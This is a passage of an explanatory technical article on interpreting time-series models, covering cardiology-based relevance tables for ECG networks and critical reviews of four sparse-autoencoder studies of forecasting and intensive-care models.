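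One statement that a cardiologist can judge now replaces thousands of coloured samples: the QRS complexes in V1 and V6 contributed 2.5 of the 3.0. The guidelines for this condition specify those leads and that part of the heartbeat.

Positive and negative relevance can cancel in these sums, however. The ST segment's total of 0.2 combines −0.2 in one lead with 0.4 in the other, and samples within a single wave may also cancel. Reporting positive and negative sums separately is therefore safer. As with the guideline scores, readers also have to compare each part's share with chance. If the software places the end of the QRS complex slightly too early, some of the QRS complex's relevance will be counted in the ST segment.

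The names in this table come from cardiology, which is an advantage, but it also means that every cue is listed under a cardiological heading. If the network relied on background noise throughout the recording, the software would divide the noise among the P-wave, the QRS complex and the ST segment. The table would look medically sound, and the original heatmap might give a better hint that something was wrong.

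Such a table has no entry for a delay. If a network recognises atrioventricular block by its long PR interval, the table could show relevance for the P-wave, the QRS complex or the flat line between them, but none of these entries means "the delay was too long". A direct test would be to lengthen the flat line in a normal recording so that the PR interval grows from 160 to 220 milliseconds, past the limit of 200, without changing the shape of either wave. If the score for atrioventricular block rises sharply, "a long PR interval" is a reasonable name for what the network uses.

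### Sparse autoencoders for forecasts and patients

All of these methods start from terms somebody chose in advance or from shapes in the data. With sparse autoencoders, researchers instead look for features inside the model and name them afterwards. They have recently begun to do this with time series models.

*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) studies Chronos-T5-Large, a general forecasting model with 710 million parameters. *TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026) studies PatchTST, a transformer for forecasting. Both use the ETT data, measurements from electricity transformers. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies five clinical models that predict outcomes such as death from the first 48 hours of intensive care records. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the input series as a combination of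 features, rather than the hidden activations, so its method needs only the model's outputs. The paper applies the method to models of ECGs, human movement, energy data and long jumps.

| Study | Source of the names | Result of switching features off | Check on the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra | Correlation with artificial series | Forecasts worse in all 392 trials | None reported |
| Liu and Xie | Correlation with statistics such as slope | Forecasts moved 1.06 to 2.97 times as much as for control features | The same statistics |
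| Oublal and colleagues | Concepts that people define by hand | Larger change than for rival methods on three of five datasets | Experts labelled the long-jump data |
| Yeo and colleagues | A language model | Predictions worse, and more so than in random order | Four clinicians rated 30 names |

### Where Chronos keeps its features

Mishra trained autoencoders with 8,192 features each at six points in the model. To name the features, he fed the model artificial series with known properties, such as a trend, a seasonal pattern or a sudden shift in level, and gave each feature the name of the property it correlated with best. For 82.8% of the features, no correlation was strong enough, so he left them unnamed.

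He then switched off features in three layers of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the series, and measured the rise in the forecast error. These are the results for 64 features per layer:

| Encoder layer | Features with a name | Most common name | Median rise | Largest rise | Error as up to 64 features go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.9% | High frequency | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
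| Middle | 25.8% | Upward level shift | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| Final | 59.8% | Seasonality | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |

The final layer has the most named features, yet removing 64 of them together slightly improved the forecasts. The middle layer has fewer named features, but it has the ones that matter most. Mishra concludes that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising periodic patterns.

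The evidence doesn't support this conclusion, because the paper doesn't break down the removal results by feature name. Almost three quarters of the features in the middle layer have no name, and the one whose removal raised the error by 38.61 could be among them. To support the claim, Mishra would have to remove the level-shift features as a group and compare the increase in error with that from removing an equally active group of seasonal features.

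The finding that all 392 removals made the forecasts worse is also weaker than it sounds. In a larger trial on the final layer, switching off any one of 200 features raised the error by almost the same amount (mean 2.37, standard deviation 0.03). But when Mishra removed more of these features together, up to all 200, the error stayed at about 3.6. If each feature's removal added 2.37 by itself, removing 200 should have raised the error far more than removing one. The autoencoder's imperfect copy of the activations probably causes nearly all of the rise, whichever feature is missing. Stevens and colleagues avoided this problem in image networks by adding the copying error back. The largest effects in the early and middle layers are too big to be explained this way, so they are probably real.

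### A feature that follows the slope

Liu and Xie avoid the problem by running both forecasts through the autoencoder, once with the feature and once without it. They also compare each feature with a control feature that is active about as often but correlates less strongly with the chosen statistic. Two features shared between variables correlated with the steepness of the series, at 0.74 and 0.72. On the three ETT datasets, removing the selected shared features changed the forecast 2.04, 2.05 and 2.40 times as much as removing their controls. For features specific to one variable, the ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but only 1.06 and 1.30 on the others.

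This is better evidence that the model uses these features, although it comes from a few hand-picked cases with 12 samples each. It shows how far the forecast moved but not whether it moved in the way the feature's name implies. If a feature stands for a steep rise, removing it should make the forecast flatter.

Their autoencoder also encourages a feature to stay on while the signal stays similar, and it reproduced PatchTST's activations more accurately than four ordinary designs. On one of the ETT datasets, however, one ordinary design's features followed the statistics more closely (an average correlation of 0.75 against 0.57). Liu and Xie say that the meaning of a feature needs separate validation. The names they give features are only partly in domain terms. An engineer knows what a slope is but would rather be told that the load rises when a factory opens.

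### Concepts without a look inside

In TimeSAE, people define a concept and supply examples of it, and a classifier then finds the combination of features that corresponds to it. This is similar to TCAV, but the boundary between examples and non-examples can be curved. Because people define the concepts, the names can come from the field the data comes from. For long jumps, experts labelled the run-up, take-off, flight and landing, and judged whether a take-off was good or bad.

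Oublal and colleagues switch off the relevant features, rebuild the series and measure how much the model's output changes. Their method produced the largest change for human movement and both energy datasets. An earlier method, CounTS, scored slightly higher for ECGs (1.86 against 1.78) and long jumps (1.89 against 1.86). A large change shows that the removed features mattered, but not that "take-off" was the right name for them. The score also compares the rebuilt series with the original, so part of the change may come from imperfect rebuilding.

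The method doesn't use the model's internals, so its features describe the series rather than the network's calculation. Oublal and colleagues call an explanation faithful if we can predict the model's output from it. By this definition, two models that always give the same output could have the same faithful explanation even if they compute that output differently.

### Names that clinicians accept

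Yeo and colleagues designed their features to resemble clinical episodes. Each feature combines a few variables with up to four time windows, which they call islands. A window has a centre μ and a width σ, and the weight of hour t is:

g(t) = exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²)

A weighting centred at hour 20 with a width of 3 hours gives hour 20 a weight of 1, hours 17 and 23 a weight of 0.61, and hours 14 and 26 a weight of 0.14. A feature could therefore stand for low blood pressure together with a high dose of a drug that raises it, both around hour 20.

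A language model read summaries of the patients who activated each feature most, then named the feature. Features associated with a high risk of death got names for conditions such as shock and respiratory failure. Four clinicians gave 30 of the names average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. This is the only one of the four studies to report expert ratings of feature names. However, the ratings measure only plausibility and cover only 30 names, while each autoencoder has 1,280 features.

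The removal tests were mostly favourable. Switching off features in order of importance made the predictions steadily worse, and more so than switching them off in random order. In a separate test, Yeo and colleagues replaced the readings that each method ranked highest with the nearest earlier or later values from the same patient. Replacing the readings chosen by their own method changed the prediction most for four of the five clinical models. For the fifth, STraTS, their method scored only 0.016, compared with 0.071 for temporal saliency rescaling. They think this network mixes the variables too thoroughly for their method to separate them.

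The time windows and the grouping by organ system made the explanations easier to read but hardly affected their faithfulness. When both were removed, the share of features that stayed within one organ system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%. Training had rewarded features for staying within one system, which makes them easier to name. But if a network uses a pattern that involves the heart and the kidneys together, the autoencoder might split it into two features that the network never uses separately.

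The researchers also had a language model turn the features into written explanations for individual patients. Clinicians preferred these to explanations written from integrated gradients for their conceptual reasoning and practical use, but the two nearly tied on faithfulness. The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers removed the features' names. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that a language model has enough medical knowledge to write a fluent explanation from almost any source.

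A stricter test of a feature's name, such as "worsening shock", would be to have an intensive care doctor edit a patient's record so that the blood pressure recovers, changing the drug doses and other readings to match. If the name is right, the feature should switch off and the predicted risk of death should fall. Restoring the feature's old value inside the network, while keeping the edited record, should then bring back much of the predicted risk.
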